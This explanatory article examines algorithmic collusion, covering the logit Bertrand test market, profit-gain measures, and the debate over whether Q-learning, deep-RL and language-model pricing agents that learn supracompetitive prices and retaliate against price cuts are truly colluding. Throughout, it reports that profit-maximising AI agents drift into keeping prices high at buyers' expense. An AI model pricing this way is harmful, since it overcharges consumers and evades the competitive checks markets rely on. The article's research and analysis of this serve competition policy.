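# Algorithmic collusion among learning pricing agents

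## What pricing agents do and what counts as collusion

"Algorithmic collusion" occurs when firms' pricing programs, rather than an agreement between managers, raise prices above the competitive level. In simulated markets, programs that learn by trial and error to maximise profit have repeatedly done this without being told to collude and with no means of communicating. Agents built on large language models have also done it, after far fewer rounds of play.

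*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports that most of the simple learning methods in its experiments settled on competitive prices. Economists disagree about the programs that do charge more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of markets in which different language models compete, describes it as disputed whether the high prices reflect coordination or are a by-product of how the agents explore. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about the word "collusion", which people use for several different things.

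### Pricing software

An online shop may use software to price thousands of products against rivals who change their own prices during the day. The OECD (2025) describes programs that set prices to meet a goal such as revenue, profit or market share, taking into account how competitors are likely to respond, and apply those prices in real time or close to it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites an estimate that algorithms helped price about a third of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015. By 2021, more than 130 companies were selling pricing software.

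The simplest programs follow a fixed rule written by a person, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival but never going below cost plus five per cent. A summary of a 2023 OECD roundtable notes that many pricing algorithms are still of this kind and do not learn. If such a rule keeps prices high, a person chose that rule. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) mentions a British case in which poster retailers had formed a cartel and used simple repricing programs to coordinate their prices on Amazon.

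A learning agent starts without a pricing rule. Its owner gives it a goal, usually profit, and a range of prices to choose from. In each round it picks a price, observes the profit, and shifts towards prices that have earned more. It also has to explore, which means occasionally trying prices that don't currently look best, because otherwise it would never discover that it had misjudged them. The simplest learners, called bandit algorithms, track only how well each price has done. Reinforcement-learning agents can also take account of their situation, such as the prices everyone charged in the last round. This matters for collusion because an agent that cannot remember a rival's price cannot respond when that rival cuts it.

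Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every price in every situation and corrects it by trial and error. Researchers like it because a few parameters describe it completely, but Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that sellers use it widely.

An LLM pricing agent uses a large language model to read market data and instructions in ordinary language and set a price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told each agent to maximise its firm's long-term profit, and after every round showed it all the prices and its own sales and profit. Because the model is already trained on large amounts of text, it can start pricing immediately, whereas a Q-learning agent may need hundreds of thousands of rounds of training. Fish and colleagues also report that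 several big airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted pricing tools that use generative AI.

In all these arrangements each firm runs its own program, but rivals can also subscribe to the same outside service. The best-known example is RealPage, whose software many American landlords use to set rents. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) describes RealPage as collecting data that landlords would normally keep private, such as rents and occupancy, using them to estimate demand, and sending back recommended rents. Firms may have a good reason to buy pricing from a specialist. But *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) explains that when competitors buy it from the same one, they raise the suspicion that they have in effect agreed to price together, and private plaintiffs have sued on that ground. The puzzle about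 programs that were never in contact does not arise here, because the rivals are connected through the service.

### The test market

To tell whether agents charge too much, an experimenter has to know the competitive price. This is hard in real markets because firms keep their costs private and analysts can only estimate demand. Most studies therefore simulate a version of Bertrand competition, a model from 1883 in which firms set their prices simultaneously and buyers then respond. In the simplest version, the products are identical and every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, so competition drives the price down to cost.

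Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, chose a gentler version for their experiments with Q-learning agents, and Fish and colleagues later gave the same market, with prices and quantities rescaled, to language models. It uses logit demand, in which buyers lean towards the better offer without all rushing to it. With $n$ sellers, the share of buyers who choose seller $i$ is

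$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i - p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a_j - p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

where $p_i$ is the seller's price, $a_i$ the quality of its product, and $a_0$ the appeal of the outside option, which means buying from none of them. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to buyers. As it shrinks towards zero the products become perfect substitutes, and the slightest undercutting takes all the sales. Each unit costs the seller a constant amount $c$, so its profit in a round is $(p_i - c)\,q_i$.

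The standard case has two sellers with quality 2, cost 1, $\mu$ = 0.25 and an outside option of 0. Take a seller who thinks only about its own price in a single round. A small increase earns more on each sale and drives some buyers away, and these effects balance when

$$p_i - c = \frac{\mu}{1 - q_i}$$

When both sellers meet this condition, neither gains by changing its price alone. Both then charge about 1.47, the competitive (or Bertrand-Nash) price of this market. Each seller serves 47 per cent of the buyers and earns about 0.223 a round.

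A single owner of both products would lose a sale only when a buyer chose neither, since a buyer who switched from one to the other would still be a customer. If $q_0$ is the share of buyers who choose neither, the monopoly price, which maximises combined profit, satisfies $p - c = \mu / q_0$. This price is about 1.92 and gives a profit of about 0.337 on each product. The share of buyers who choose neither rises from 6 per cent to 27 per cent.

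A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, which is 1.47 in this market. The competitive price is already 47 per cent above cost, because the products differ and some customers would rather pay a little more than switch. A price well above cost is therefore not evidence of collusion.

To compare results across markets, researchers convert profits to a common scale. The profit gain is

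$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit that the agents earn, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. Zero means competition and 1 means full monopoly. Suppose both agents settle at a price of 1.70. Each earns about 0.304, and the profit gain is (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71.

In that example, a price of 1.70 is halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices but yields 71 per cent of the extra profit, because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and hardly at all near the monopoly price. So a profit gain of 0.7 or 0.8 does not mean that prices have moved 70 or 80 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Small values can also mislead, because Q-learning agents choose from a short list of prices that may not include the exact competitive one. Calvano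 and colleagues calculate that, in their set-up, rounding up to the next price on the list produces a profit gain of about 0.12.

Bichler and colleagues argue that if collusion doesn't appear in this small market, it is even less likely where demand and supply fluctuate, and that if it does appear, that is a strong sign that it could occur in more complex settings too. The first claim seems safer than the second, because two sellers who never leave, face no new competitors and see each other's every price have close to the easiest possible conditions for keeping prices high.

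### Why high prices can last

In a single round, neither seller has a reason to keep its price at 1.92. If one charges that much, the other earns the most profit by charging about 1.66.

| Situation | Price | Share of buyers | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers at the competitive price | 1.47 | 47% | 0.223 |
| Both sellers at the monopoly price | 1.92 | 36% | 0.337 |
| One seller undercuts | 1.66 | 62% | 0.412 |
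| Its rival, still at the monopoly price | 1.92 | 22% | 0.201 |

The rival now earns less than it would under competition, so it has an incentive to respond. Its best reply to a price of 1.66 is about 1.55, the best reply to that is about 1.51, and the cuts get smaller until both sellers charge 1.47.

When sellers compete repeatedly rather than once, a price cut today can affect the prices their rivals charge later. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) illustrates this with a simple rule. A seller charges the high price as long as everyone has always done so, and once anyone has cut, it charges the competitive price from then on. If both sellers follow this rule, a seller that cuts its price earns higher profits for one round and competitive profits in every round after that.

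Whether that is worth it depends on how much the seller cares about later rounds. The discount factor $\delta$ expresses this: with $\delta$ = 0.95, a profit in the next round counts for 95 per cent of the same profit now. Writing $\pi^D$ for the profit from undercutting, a seller does better to keep the price up if

$$\frac{\pi^M}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}$$

which rearranges to

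$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{\pi^D - \pi^M}{\pi^D - \pi^N} = \frac{0.4117 - 0.3375}{0.4117 - 0.2229} \approx 0.39$$

According to Calvano and colleagues, keeping to the monopoly price is worth more than undercutting when the discount factor is above about 0.4. Their agents mostly used a discount factor of 0.95, at which keeping to the monopoly price is worth about 6.75 in total and undercutting about 4.65.

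The punishment can also be temporary. A single round at competitive prices, followed by a return to the monopoly price, is enough to make undercutting unprofitable once the discount factor exceeds about 0.65. Carrying out the punishment requires no self-sacrifice, because the competitive price is each seller's best reply when the other charges it too. This matters because a rival might not believe a threat that would hurt the seller making it. Harrington compares the arrangement to a self-enforcing contract, which each firm keeps out of self-interest, without a court to enforce it.

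The argument holds only if the sellers can see each other's prices, remember them, and have no final round that everyone knows about. Seeing prices is often easy online. Amazon, for example, lets sellers look up current and past prices automatically. If there were a known final round, both sellers would compete in it because neither could be punished afterwards. They would then also compete in the round before, and so on back to the start.

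Even under these conditions, the theory shows only that high prices *can* last. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including permanent competition, but the theorem does not predict which outcome they will reach or how. A seller has reason to follow a rule like Harrington's only if it believes the others follow it too, and human cartels have often needed meetings to establish that belief. Researchers had to run experiments to find out whether programs could coordinate in this way by trial and error.

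### Three questions in one word

Economists call collusion explicit when sellers communicate and agree to restrict competition. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without communicating because each expects rivals to retaliate against a price cut. In both cases, sellers weigh the gain from a price cut against the loss from retaliation in the same way. But Sethi (2026) notes in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that the law has traditionally allowed companies to watch and match each other's prices, but not to agree on them.

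Someone who claims that two pricing agents collude may mean that their prices are high, that a strategy of retaliation keeps them high, or that there was an agreement. These are separate claims, and one can be true without the others. In Harrington's example, firms lobby the government for a minimum price. If they succeed, prices are high, but no threat of retaliation keeps them high. A cartel whose members all secretly undercut one another has an agreement but not high prices. Two petrol stations across the road from each other may have high prices and a well-understood threat of retaliation even if their owners have never spoken.

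Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, modeled two pricing algorithms and deliberately closed off every channel for explicit or implicit collusion. Prices still repeatedly returned to the collusive level, so the model produced high prices without either kind of collusion.

Researchers use two main definitions to sort such cases. Under Harrington's, the narrower one, firms collude when their strategies contain a reward-punishment scheme, which rewards a firm for keeping to the high price and punishes it for deviating. The high price is only the result of collusion. Under this definition, Cho and Williams's algorithms do not collude.

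Harrington also helped write the broad definition, with Abada, Lambin and Meylahn. Fish and colleagues quote the group as saying that it is too early to define algorithmic collusion precisely, so for now the group applies the term whenever "supracompetitive outcomes are produced by learning algorithms without human design to produce those outcomes". This definition requires neither retaliation nor agreement. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* adopts it, interprets it as requiring that the high prices persist, and adds the same group's condition that the algorithms should be ones that firms might realistically use.

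The argument for the broad definition is that high prices hurt buyers whatever strategy produces them. Calvano and colleagues defend the narrow definition on practical grounds. If agents charge high prices only because they have failed to learn that undercutting would be profitable, they are performing poorly, and their owners would probably soon replace them. High prices sustained by retaliation are more worrying because each agent is doing about as well as it can, so no owner has a reason to intervene.

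This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that owners can recognise the failure. Harrington's own account of how such programs would enter a market suggests that owners might not. Two managers each install a learning program without understanding how it works, see profits rise after a while, and are pleased to keep it. They would be just as pleased if both programs had arrived at high prices by mistake, at least until a competitor appeared that could exploit the programs.

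Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’*, prefers to reserve "collusion" for cases where the choices of two or more parties together produce the high price, and to treat it as one kind of non-competitive behaviour. A single seller can then behave non-competitively without colluding, and Hartline thinks regulators should act against that too. Rules aimed only at retaliation would miss it. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports a proof by five computer scientists that seemingly harmless algorithms, each pursuing its own profit, can sometimes leave buyers with high prices, so requiring programs that cannot make threats may not be enough.

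The definition also determines what an experiment has to measure. Under the broad definition, the experimenter only has to let the agents run until they settle and then compare their prices with 1.47. That comparison cannot establish collusion in the narrow sense, because agents that would punish a price cut may charge the same prices as agents that have stopped trying lower ones. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to force one agent to cut its price and observe how the other responds.

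## How Q-learning agents learn high prices, and whether that is collusion

Calvano and colleagues ran this test on pairs of Q-learning agents. When they forced one agent to undercut, the other lowered its price too, and a few rounds later both were back at their old high prices. Economists still disagree about whether this response keeps the prices high, and their disagreement is about details of the algorithm.

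### How a Q-learning agent works

In the standard experiment, an agent chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. Its state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each price in each state, or 3,375 entries in total. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit the agent would earn by charging that price in that state and choosing as well as it can afterwards.

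After every round the agent corrects a single entry, the one for the price it has just charged in the state it was in:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the old state, $p$ the price charged, $\pi$ the profit earned and $s'$ the new state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one round's experience moves the entry, and $\delta$ is the discount factor.

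Suppose an entry stands at 5.00, which is what a steady profit of 0.25 a round is worth when $\delta$ = 0.95. The agent charges that price, earns 0.30, and arrives in a state whose best entry is 5.20. With a learning rate of 0.15, the new value is

$$0.85 \times 5.00 + 0.15 \times (0.30 + 0.95 \times 5.20) = 4.25 + 0.786 = 5.036$$

This round's experience pointed to a value of 5.24, and the entry moved 15 per cent of the way there.

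Because the state includes the rival's last price, an agent can learn, without being explicitly programmed, to charge 1.78 after a round in which both charged 1.78, and 1.54 after a round in which the rival undercut. The rival can learn in the same way that undercutting is unprofitable in the long run. If a price cut adds 0.05 to this round's profit but leads to a state worth 0.10 less, the update rule will move the entry for the cut below the entry for the old price.

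Calvano and colleagues made each agent explore by having it pick a price at random with probability $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$, where $t$ counts the rounds. In their main experiment $\beta$ was 0.000004, so the agents chose entirely at random at first, 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 rounds, and 2 per cent of the time after a million. Each agent visited each entry of its table about 20 times through random choices alone.

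A single Q-learner in a market that does not change will find the best strategy, provided that it keeps trying every price in every state while its exploration gradually fades. The proof, from 1992, assumes that the same price in the same state always has the same consequences on average. That assumption fails when a rival is also learning, because what an agent earns from charging 1.78 depends on the rival's price, and the rival behaves differently as it learns. Many entries in the agent's table therefore reflect how the rival used to behave. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, calls this a moving-target problem. Two learners may never settle on fixed strategies, and if they do, those strategies may be poor replies to each other, so researchers have to run the simulation to find out.

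### What the agents learned

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration and ran 1,000 sessions for each. They treated learning as complete once neither agent's preferred price in any of the 225 states had changed for 100,000 rounds, and nearly all sessions reached that point. The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across these combinations and 0.85 in the main experiment.

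Prices were less extreme than one might infer from that figure. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and found an average price of about 1.78, two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price.

The agents coordinated in different ways from session to session. In 28 per cent of the sessions of the main experiment, both agents settled on the same constant price, and in 37 per cent they settled on different constant prices. In the remaining sessions prices cycled, usually every two rounds.

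About half of the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at the prices the agents had settled on, neither could have done better by changing its strategy while the other kept to its own. Agents that fell short of the best choice usually did so by little, and the average loss was 0.2 per cent. They responded less well to situations that no longer arose, and they almost never learned a strategy that was optimal in all 225 states.

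To test whether the agents were colluding or were simply bad at competing, Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that make collusion possible. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that agents cared little about later retaliation, the profit gain fell to 0.16. When they removed the agents' memory of past prices, it fell to slightly more than rounding to the price grid can produce. Below a discount factor of 0.35, however, the profit gain rose a little again, which they attribute to a side effect of the discount factor on the speed of learning.

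High prices also survived most changes to the market:

| Change to the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Main experiment, two sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 0.76 |
| Demand varies at random, moderately or strongly | 0.80 or 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

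The figures for three and four sellers probably understate what such agents can learn. A third seller enlarges the table from 3,375 entries to about 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, but the agents explored for no longer than with two sellers. With more exploration, three sellers reached about 0.75. In early laboratory experiments with people, two sellers often kept prices high without talking, three rarely did, and four almost never did, though some later experiments found more coordination.

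Random entry weakened collusion the most. With it, fewer than one session in ten ended in equilibrium, punishments were mild, and undercutting was often profitable. Real markets have entry and usually several of these complications at once, but Calvano and colleagues tested them one at a time.

### The forced price cut

Once a pair had settled, the experimenters forced one agent to charge less for a single round. Both agents then followed the strategies they had learned. The table shows a typical case in which both agents start at a price of 1.78. The profits follow from the market's demand formula.

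| Round | Price of the agent forced to cut | Rival's price | Profit of the agent forced to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| 1 (forced) | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.25 |
| After another 5 to 7 rounds | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |

The cut earns the agent an extra 0.03 in the first round, and the rival's response costs it 0.07 in the second. Prices then climb back gradually. Over the whole episode, the agent loses 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits, and the cut is unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

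The punishment is milder than theory would allow, since prices stay above the competitive level throughout. It is also temporary, and none of the agents learned to answer a price cut with competitive prices forever. This is because agents sometimes undercut by chance while exploring, so a pair that punished every cut permanently would soon be stuck at low prices.

Calvano and colleagues considered another explanation, in which the two strategies form a stable system that drifts back to its resting point after any disturbance. They thought the response to small price cuts was evidence against this, because a system that only drifted back would not be expected to move further away first. When they forced one agent to cut its price slightly, from 1.78 to 1.74, both agents cut further in the next round, to around 1.55, before their prices recovered.

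### Other markets and other learners

Before the 2020 paper, a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak had already found Q-learning agents earning more than they would under competition. The agents chose how much to produce rather than what to charge, and producing less raises the market price. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) reports that the agents' average profits were above the competitive level and below the monopoly level in every setting Waltman and Kaymak tried.

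Some of Waltman and Kaymak's agents gave no weight to the future and had no memory, so they could not punish anyone, yet they restricted output even more than the others. Calvano and colleagues therefore suspected that Waltman and Kaymak's agents had failed to learn the best strategy, so they put a lot of effort into testing the strategies behind their own results.

Klein changed the timing so that two sellers of identical products took turns setting prices, each seeing only the rival's current price when it moved. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, 241 of them at the monopoly price. When one agent was forced to cut its price, a price war followed that left that agent worse off, and then prices jumped back up. With 25 possible prices, hardly any runs ended in equilibrium. Prices fell in small steps until one agent, always the same one in a given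 run, raised its price sharply and the decline began again. Petrol prices in some cities follow a similar pattern. Average profits stayed above Klein's competitive benchmark, but the agent that kept raising its price earned less than its rival and could have done better. Having only seven possible prices seems to have made a real equilibrium much easier to find.

In these experiments, agents can see when a rival cuts its price. In 2021, Calvano's team instead studied a market where sellers cannot observe changes in demand or perfectly monitor one another, so they can mistake a drop in demand for a rival's cheating. Ye reports that the Q-learning agents still sustained tacit collusion.

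Ye's agents see the state of demand before they set a price. In theory, patient colluding firms charge more in a boom, while less patient ones have to charge less because undercutting is most profitable then. The agents reproduced both patterns. When Ye removed the impatient agents' memory of past prices, every simulation ended at the competitive price, which is good evidence that these agents needed memory to keep prices high. The patient agents could still charge more in booms without that memory.

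Newer agents replace the table with a neural network, which generalises from one price to similar ones. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) tests two common methods of this kind, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation, in markets with three and five sellers. It reports prices above the competitive benchmark throughout, even when each agent could see only its own price.

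This result is weaker evidence of collusion than it sounds. An agent that sees only its own price cannot react to a rival's cut, so retaliation is unlikely to explain the high prices in those runs. The benchmark is also doubtful in one version of the market, where every buyer buys from someone and each seller's share of buyers is proportional to how far its price lies below 2. The paper uses a competitive price of 1.01 and a monopoly price of 1.50, but its demand formula implies that three sellers would charge about 1.60 without any coordination if each maximised its profit in a single round.

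*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) is closer to the 2020 experiment. Frick tested a method called soft actor-critic in the same two-seller market. One network estimates the value of each price, another chooses the price, and the agent explores more where its estimates are poor. The agents can choose any price within a range rather than one of 15. In 36 per cent of the cases tested, they kept prices high with punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the other cases with high prices, an agent could typically have gained by deviating, but only by hundredths of a per cent.

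### What the retaliation proves

*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) made the most detailed case against the 2020 interpretation. One of its criticisms was that Calvano and colleagues had mostly reported averages, which could hide sessions in which nothing like punishment occurred. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later answered this criticism by examining each of their 1,024 pairs individually. In 1,013 pairs, the rival lowered its price after the other agent was forced to cut its own, and in 1,006 pairs, prices later returned to where they had been.

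Another criticism has held up better. Den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies that are not in equilibrium can produce the same pattern of apparent punishment and forgiveness. Suppose two sellers, A and B, can charge only the competitive or the monopoly price. Both charge the low price after a round in which A alone undercut, and the high price after any other round. If an experimenter forces A to cut, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and the high price in the one after, and A loses money overall. But testing a single cut by A does not reveal that B can undercut A in every round without any response, and would earn 0.368 a round instead of 0.338.

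With only two prices there are 256 possible pairs of strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could check them all for equilibria. They then ran 1,000 simulations of the learning agents. About 43 per cent of the simulations reached an equilibrium with rewards and punishments, nearly 4 per cent reached the equilibrium in which both agents always compete, and 53 per cent settled on strategies that were not in equilibrium. Both agents nevertheless charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so a good part of the high pricing in this small market occurred without a collusive equilibrium. They do not claim that the same proportions hold with 15 prices, where the number of strategy pairs has hundreds of digits.

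For the market with 15 prices, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one agent's finished strategy fixed and calculated the best reply to it. They confirmed that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But the best plan over many rounds raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average, and at least one agent could gain in all but one of the 1,024 pairs.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 2020 results, in which half the sessions ended in equilibrium and the average loss was 0.2 per cent. Part of the gap comes from how the loss was measured. Calvano and colleagues calculated the loss from one wrong choice followed by perfect play, and with a discount factor of 0.95, a loss of 0.2 per cent at every choice adds up to about 4 per cent. But a pair in equilibrium would score zero on both measures, so the training probably matters too. The 2026 agents trained for a fixed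 two million rounds, restarting from random prices every 10,000 rounds, whereas the 2020 agents trained until their strategies stopped changing.

Price increases can also set off the response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced agents to raise their price to the monopoly level, which a cartel should welcome. In 960 of 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and then both returned to their old prices. Epivent and Lambin had found the same reaction earlier. A cartel could in theory punish every departure from the agreed price, but they note that nobody has documented a human cartel that does.

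The return to high prices is even less informative. In nine pairs out of ten, the two strategies lead back to the same prices from all 225 states, so prices would recover after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found nearly the same proportion and took it as a sign of robust cooperation. Their argument from small price cuts is also weaker, because prices also dip after increases.

Calvano's team has defended its interpretation in a later paper, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise. The team distinguishes genuine from spurious collusion and counts its 2020 results as genuine because agents respond to price cuts and prices fall when agents care less about the future. It classes high prices as spurious collusion when agents start with very optimistic tables. In its 2020 paper, the team had used a version of that set-up as a robustness check and described those agents as learning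 to collude almost perfectly.

The dependence on the discount factor is the better of the two arguments. An agent that charged high prices merely because it had learned badly would probably not compete harder when future profits count for less. The agents do retaliate, and this makes the most obvious kind of cheating unprofitable. Harrington's definition of collusion seems to require that retaliation make cheating unprofitable in general. It is unresolved whether it does, and the 2026 calculations suggest that for many pairs it does not.

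### Too little exploration, or the wrong kind

Q-learning agents may fail to discover profitable undercutting because they explore too little. Abada and Lambin also found high prices among Q-learning agents that buy, store and sell goods in a market modelled on energy trading. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin named insufficient exploration as one of the causes and called the outcomes only "seemingly collusive".

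A Q-learning agent revises its Q-table entry for a price only when it charges that price. If it tried a lower price at a bad moment, perhaps when the rival's price was also low, the entry may be too low. Once exploration has faded, the agent never charges that price again, so it never corrects the entry.

Within the range that Calvano and colleagues (2020) tested, agents that explored more before settling down generally earned higher profits, and their strategies were more often in equilibrium. These results do not fit the explanation that high prices come only from too little exploration, because more exploration should then have lowered prices.

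Collusion can weaken or disappear when agents never stop exploring. Bichler and colleagues cite an analysis in which Q-learning agents with enough exploration do not collude, and den Boer and colleagues found that a constant exploration rate of 10 per cent could lower collusion substantially. Their analysis of the two-price market shows why. When a rival picks its prices at random, an agent cannot provoke or prevent punishment, so its best strategy is to charge the same price whatever happened in the previous period. Collusive equilibria exist only when the probability of a random choice is below about one half, and the more forgiving kind only when it is below 29 per cent. In the simulations, agents began to reach these equilibria just after the probability fell below those thresholds.

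High prices therefore depend on exploration fading, and the designer decides whether it does. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) similarly reports that the prominent findings of collusion in the Q-learning literature come from identical agents whose exploration declines, and that other papers find collusion fragile.

*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) examines whether firms would choose settings that produce high prices. In its model, two owners each pick an exploration level for their Q-learning agent and then collect its long-run profits. In every equilibrium of this game, both earn more than they would under competition. They tend to choose more exploration than would be best for them jointly, so they still compete through their choice of settings. The owners can change only how much their agents explore and cannot switch to a different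 algorithm.

### How long it takes

In the 2020 experiments, learning took from 400,000 to several million rounds, and about 850,000 at the midpoint of the settings. If prices changed every hour, 850,000 rounds would take about 97 years.

Den Boer and colleagues object that the collusive profits come too late to matter to the firm, and that its early profits have nothing to do with collusion. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 rounds add less than 0.1 per cent to the total value of a firm's profits. During those rounds the agents have barely begun to learn, and pick nearly all their prices at random. They still earn more than competitive firms would, but only because most of the prices on the list are above the competitive one. If the list were centred on the competitive price, choosing at random would earn 22 to 26 per cent less than competition.

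The figure of 165 rounds should not be taken too literally, because no real firm is as impatient as a discount factor of 0.95 an hour implies. Such a firm would value a profit at this time tomorrow at 29 per cent of the same profit now. Den Boer and colleagues give 0.9999 as a reasonable value for prices that change daily. But Q-learning works badly when the discount factor is very close to 1, and in their two-price market the collusive equilibria then disappeared. Frick avoids this problem by having agents maximise average profit, which needs no discount factor.

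A century is too long for even a patient firm to wait for its agents to learn. Calvano and colleagues offered several replies to this objection. Profits start to rise well before learning is complete. In financial markets, a million rounds could pass in days or even hours, although their model does not describe such markets. They also suggested training the agents before they enter the market and using faster algorithms, and these two ideas have since received more attention.

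Each pair of pricing agents develops its own way of coordinating, so training in advance works less well for pricing than for board games, where most of what a program learns by playing against itself carries over to other opponents. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents trained in different sessions, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The agents kept learning, and the profit gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its old level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents that had not trained together and switched learning off. Their measure, based on prices instead of profits, fell from 0.67 to 0.13 and could not recover without further learning.

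The recovery takes tens of thousands of rounds, and at one round per hour, even 10,000 rounds take more than a year. Advance training also needs a realistic simulation of the market, but den Boer and colleagues point out that a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them. A supplier could avoid the slow recovery by training two agents together and selling one to each competitor, but that would be coordination by design.

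One variation in experiments by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn gives this reply some support. Their trained agents, too, mostly returned to competitive prices when paired with agents they had not trained with. But when the agents could see only their own last price, high prices carried over to new partners. Such agents cannot respond to a rival's price cut, so the high pricing that carried over involved no retaliation.

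Faster algorithms have done more to weaken the objection that agents learn too slowly to collude. Frick's agents needed about 50,000 rounds, or six years of hourly prices. Hettich had earlier used deep Q-learning to speed up learning, though in Frick's view not enough for real markets. Six years is still a long time for a market to stay unchanged, and most of Frick's pairs of agents did not reach a collusive equilibrium. But the learning time has fallen by a factor of about 20, and language models need far fewer rounds. The objection is therefore convincing against tabular Q-learning, but not against pricing agents in general.

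### Whether a firm would keep such an agent

In nearly all these experiments, every seller uses the same algorithm. This is central to the argument in the version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science*. The competitors start at the same moment, with the same settings and list of possible prices, and the paper suggests that so much synchronisation would itself require a cartel agreement. The 2020 experiments also build the price list and the starting table from information about demand that the firms are not supposed to have.

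Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. Calvano and colleagues also obtained high profits with other starting tables and price lists, and den Boer and colleagues expect that moderately different learning rates would not change the outcome much. Rivals might also use similar software without agreeing to, because one product leads the market, as Schlechtinger and colleagues assume. Having the agents start at different times is a more serious test, and having them compete against a different kind of algorithm is the most serious.

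Den Boer and colleagues ran one such test with Exp3, a well-known bandit algorithm that ignores rivals' prices. Unlike Q-learning, Exp3 is guaranteed to keep its regret below a known limit, whatever its rival does. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, given the prices its rival actually set.

With a discount factor of 0.9999, the discounted profit gains over the first 84,516 rounds were as follows.

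| Seller's algorithm | Against Q-learning | Against Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A seller earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning, whichever algorithm its rival uses, but two firms that both use Exp3 earn less than two that both use Q-learning. The choice of algorithm is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, like the choice of price, and den Boer and colleagues conclude that rational firms would not independently settle on Q-learning.

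The table shows less about trained agents, because after 84,516 rounds a Q-learning agent with these settings still picks its price at random 71 per cent of the time. Its profit gain of 0.49 against another Q-learner is almost exactly what random pricing earns, so Exp3 is beating an agent that has hardly begun to use what it has learned. At a discount factor of 0.95, where only the first 165 rounds count, the two algorithms do about equally well. The relevant evidence on agents that have finished learning comes from the dispute over best replies. Calvano and colleagues saw very little scope for exploitation, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an average gain of 17.5 per cent.

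Both calculations assume that the rival knows the agent's strategy and that the agent has stopped learning. A real competitor would have to discover the weakness by experimenting against an agent that might adapt. Exploitation is therefore harder than the 17.5 per cent figure implies, though competitors would have plenty of time to try if a firm used the same agent for years.

Den Boer and colleagues accept that algorithmic collusion is possible. They ask for evidence from agents that face random and unknown demand, are not synchronised at the start, benefit by the firm's own measure of profit, and perform reasonably well against sensible competitive algorithms. An agent that meets the last condition would probably need one component that looks for a profitable high price, another that competes, and a third that works out which suits the current opponent. Such programs can be built, and den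 Boer has worked on two, one with Meylahn and one with Loots. But their designers intended them to collude, whereas the Q-learning agents were programmed only to maximise profit.

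## High prices that no threat of punishment supports

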